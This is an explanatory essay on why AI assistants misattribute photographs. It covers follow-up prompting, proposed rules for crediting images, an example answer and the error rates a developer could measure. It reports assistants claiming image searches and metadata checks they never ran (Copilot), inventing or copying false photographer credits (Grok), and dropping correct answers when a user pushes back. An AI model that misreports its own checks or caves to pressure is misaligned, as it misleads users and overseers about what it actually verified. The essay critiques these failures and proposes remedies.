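Even without retraining a model, users can improve their questions. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online claims, recommends following a chatbot's first answer with a request for the evidence on both sides. Simon Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, describes an example about Shirley Slade, an American pilot in the Second World War. Google's AI Mode usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally got it wrong. Caulfield then asked for the evidence for and against the photo being real. The reply began with a claim that there was compelling evidence both ways and ended with a firm conclusion that the photo was fake.

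Unlike "Who took this photo of Shirley Slade?", this question doesn't assume that the picture's caption is accurate. It also asks the assistant to look for pages that contradict its first answer. Willison notes that the wrong first answers in this case were accurate summaries of false material online, not inventions. The example therefore shows the method working against a false story that others had already spread. If an assistant has made up a photographer, there may be no page that contradicts it.

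Caulfield tested the approach on a larger scale while working with Google on teaching material. He ran more than a thousand tests in AI Mode and graded the answers with an automatic rater he had built, as he reports in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*. On average, nearly any neutral follow-up improved the answers, even "What should a person know about this issue?", but follow-ups about evidence were the most useful for his purposes. He recommends asking for the evidence in a second step because the first answer establishes the context. When he asked for the evidence about a bowling company straight away, the answer didn't address the decline of community life, which was what interested him, and was closer to advice on where to go bowling.

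These are encouraging results from someone who has worked on the problem for years, but they are informal. Caulfield gives no error rates, and his own rater did the grading. His worked example is a text claim, and he describes a longer fact-checking prompt of his, which he uses mainly for text, as "a bit iffy on images, like all LLMs". In a discussion with readers, he explains that he tests prompts by comparing the output with a reference answer for a specific claim, and that open-ended questions are harder to test this way. "Is this a real photo of Shirley Slade?" contains a specific claim, but "Who took this?" is open-ended, so the prompting method has the least support for the question that most directly invites a false credit.

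The wording of a follow-up matters because expressing doubt can make an answer worse. The technology company TELUS Digital tested four models on 200 maths and reasoning questions, using follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong", eCommerceNews reports. After "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers and fixed some mistakes, whereas GPT-5.2 was more likely to change its answers, including some correct ones, according to Digital Journal. The question pushes the model to change its answer without telling it what to check. If a user asks it about a real photograph, an assistant might withdraw a correct credit.

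Asking for evidence on both sides carries a milder version of the same risk. The assistant may find something suspicious about a genuine picture, and Caulfield's example doesn't show how often that happens.

Few people will use the method unprompted. Caulfield guesses that someone who asks for evidence on both sides has done more than 99% of people would, and he wants companies to build such follow-ups into their products. An assistant could run the second step itself before showing any answer, so the user wouldn't see a false first answer.

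### Rules for the answer

Some developers have published general principles that apply here. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and rank a confident wrong answer last. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is. An assistant that followed either document would not report an image search it never ran. But these principles don't settle whether a similar picture on an agency's website is enough to name a photographer.

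More specific rules could follow from the failures that fact-checkers have documented:

1. Name a photographer only when a retrieved page shows the same picture with that credit.
2. Keep what is visible in the picture apart from what the assistant infers.
3. Report only checks that appear in the system's log.
4. Say so when no tool for detecting synthetic images has run.

Nobody appears to have tested these four rules together.

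The first rule would have blocked Grok's credit to Rodi Said, since Said's photograph of a Yazidi girl is a different picture. The rule needs to be stricter for synthetic images, because people attach false credits to them. The AI-generated Ceuta border picture circulated on Instagram with "Photo: Reuters" underneath, so a page did show the same picture with that credit. The assistant should state a credit as fact only if the page showing it belongs to the photographer, the agency or a publisher with reason to know. Otherwise, it can say that an Instagram user credits Reuters and that it found no Reuters page with the picture.

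A chatbot should use image-matching software to check whether two pictures match. Reverse image search tools build a digital fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes and textures, according to CJR, and a developer can set a threshold for how closely two fingerprints must agree. A language model that compares two written descriptions could easily accept a lookalike. Even a close match may be an agency photograph that somebody has altered with AI. In that case, the chatbot should credit the photographer for the original and say that this copy differs from it.

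Checking whether a page supports a statement is also difficult. In *MAVIS*, Song, Park and Kim (2026) built a benchmark of questions about pictures in which every sentence of the answer should cite a document. While preparing it, they tested how well several small models could judge whether a document supported a fact. The best scored 53.7 out of 100 on text and 50.1 on images, on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches. Larger models may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that a second model will catch a false citation.

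There is better evidence for the second rule. Song and colleagues tested four larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that they made up information more often when citing an image than when citing text. The models seemed to read into an image what the surrounding material led them to expect. Having the model extract what each document showed before writing the answer reduced the problem. An assistant could likewise list the brown water, the shop signs and the number plates in an uploaded picture before considering which town they suggest. The models tested date from 2024, and the questions came from Reddit users who wanted information about something in a picture, not about where the picture came from.

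The third and fourth rules are easiest to enforce outside the model. An instruction in the prompt may not be enough. When Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements on visual evidence, most of them described missing images more often. A program can write the list of checks from the log and delete any other claim about a check. If the log has no entry for a watermark detector, the program adds a note that none ran. It would have deleted the claims about metadata, a Yandex search and copyright records from Copilot's report on "John Smith", assuming that none of those steps happened.

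### One synthetic picture, two answers

In the earlier example of the made-up picture of a flooded street, the assistant runs a reverse image search and finds no copy. The closest result is a genuine agency photograph of a town in northern Italy that flooded on 17 May 2023. It shows similar arcades and the same brown water, but the shopfronts and cars are different. The uploaded file is a screenshot with no metadata, and the assistant has no watermark detector.

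Without the rules, the assistant treats the lookalike as a match. It copies the town, the date and the photographer's name from the agency's caption, which is accurate but describes a different picture. It then says that a reverse image search confirmed these details.

With the rules, the answer could read:

> I can't tell who made this picture, or whether it is a photograph or AI-generated. It shows a flooded street with brown water, arcades and Italian shop signs. The street resembles one in a town that flooded in May 2023, but that doesn't show where the picture came from. An image search found no copy. The closest result is an agency photograph of a different street, so its credit doesn't apply here. The file contained no metadata. I did not run a tool for detecting AI-generated images.

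This answer is correct even though the assistant didn't recognise the picture as synthetic. It would also be correct for a real photo someone took on a phone that morning, which matters because the assistant can't tell the two apart.

The sentence about the resemblance is the riskiest part because a user might remember the town and forget the qualification. An assistant could reasonably leave that sentence out unless the user asked about the location. If a SynthID check had found a watermark across most of the image, the first sentence should say that AI made or edited most of it. The assistant still shouldn't name the person responsible without a post or page that identifies them.

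### What the rules would cost

Assistants can help find where real photographs were taken, and a strict ban on inference would prevent this. Most models in the Tow Center's tests could read out-of-focus signs in a picture of a "No Kings Day" protest in Los Angeles, which helped them find exactly where the photographer had stood. CJR points out that this may work better than reverse image search for a picture with no copies online, such as one posted by a witness. Caulfield told CJR that the value lies in getting "a place or a clue you can go verify". The rules allow the assistant to offer such a clue if it labels the clue as an inference.

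The restriction on names has a bigger downside. Perplexity credited the Valencia flood photograph correctly after working out the event and then searching for people who had photographed it. If it never found a page with the picture, the restriction would have suppressed a correct answer. But Grok could have arrived at the name Rodi Said the same way. That method is unreliable when the picture may have no photographer, so losing a few correct guesses seems acceptable. A better image search would recover many of them.

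Warnings don't help people who don't read them. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, the developer Glyph complains that chatbots print warnings in small grey text that mainly shifts responsibility to the user, and proposes a checkbox next to every claim instead. Few people check sources either. The online course The Bullshit Machines cites a 2025 Pew study in which users who saw an AI summary in Google's search results clicked on its sources only 1% of the time. If an answer names a photographer and adds a general warning underneath, many readers will therefore accept the name and miss the warning, whereas leaving the name out doesn't depend on anyone reading a warning.

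Hedging every sentence is no better, because readers learn nothing from a hedge that appears regardless of the evidence. The Tow Center found that models often used phrases such as "likely" and "appears to be" when they had correctly identified a picture as real, but gave other, wrong answers confidently. When the assistant has found the AP's own page with the picture of Yazan Abu Ful, it should say plainly that Jehad Alshrafi took the picture.

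Cautious answers can also cast doubt on real pictures. An assistant may accurately say "I can't tell whether this is a photograph" about an eyewitness picture from a war, but someone who wants to dismiss the picture can post that sentence as evidence that it is fake. This would harm the people who photographed the graves in Minab or hungry children in Gaza. The assistant can reduce the harm by adding that a failed search is not evidence of AI generation, and by checking again once agencies have had time to publish. It can't prevent the harm entirely, because early on there may be nothing that distinguishes the real picture from a good fake.

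### What a developer should measure

A developer needs at least four separate error rates to see whether a change has helped.

| Measure | Test images | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| False credits | Synthetic and real | The answer names a photographer, agency or outlet that isn't the source |
| False events | Synthetic and real | The answer states a wrong event, place or date as fact |
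| Real images called fake | Real | The answer says that AI made a camera photograph |
| Needless abstention | Real, with an origin that a search can find | The answer leaves out an origin that the assistant could have established |

Any one of these is easy to improve at the expense of another. An assistant that always abstains makes no errors on the first three but fails the fourth completely. The developer should also report false credits separately for synthetic and real images, because a good search tool could reduce false credits for real images without changing the number for synthetic ones.

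An overall score for how well an answer's sources support it can hide the worst errors. Song and colleagues give each sentence a support score of 1, 0.5 or 0 and average them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i, C_i),$$

where $s(a_i, C_i)$ is the score for sentence $a_i$ and its cited documents $C_i$. An answer with nine well-supported sentences about a flood and one invented photographer scores 0.9. The measure is useful for tracking unsupported statements in general, but someone still has to count the false names.

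False reports of checks should be counted separately, and this count is the easiest to produce. A program can compare every search or metadata check mentioned in an answer with the log, even if nobody knows where the picture came from. The four main measures need test images of known origin, which a developer can get by generating some and licensing others from agencies and unpublished photographers.

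The test should ask about each image many times. If an assistant gives a false credit in 2% of its answers about a picture, a single question will probably miss the problem, but if 50 users ask about the same viral post, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a false credit. A test of a few hundred images could also easily miss a false-credit rate of 0.3%, which would produce about 3,000 false credits a day if the assistant answered a million such questions daily.
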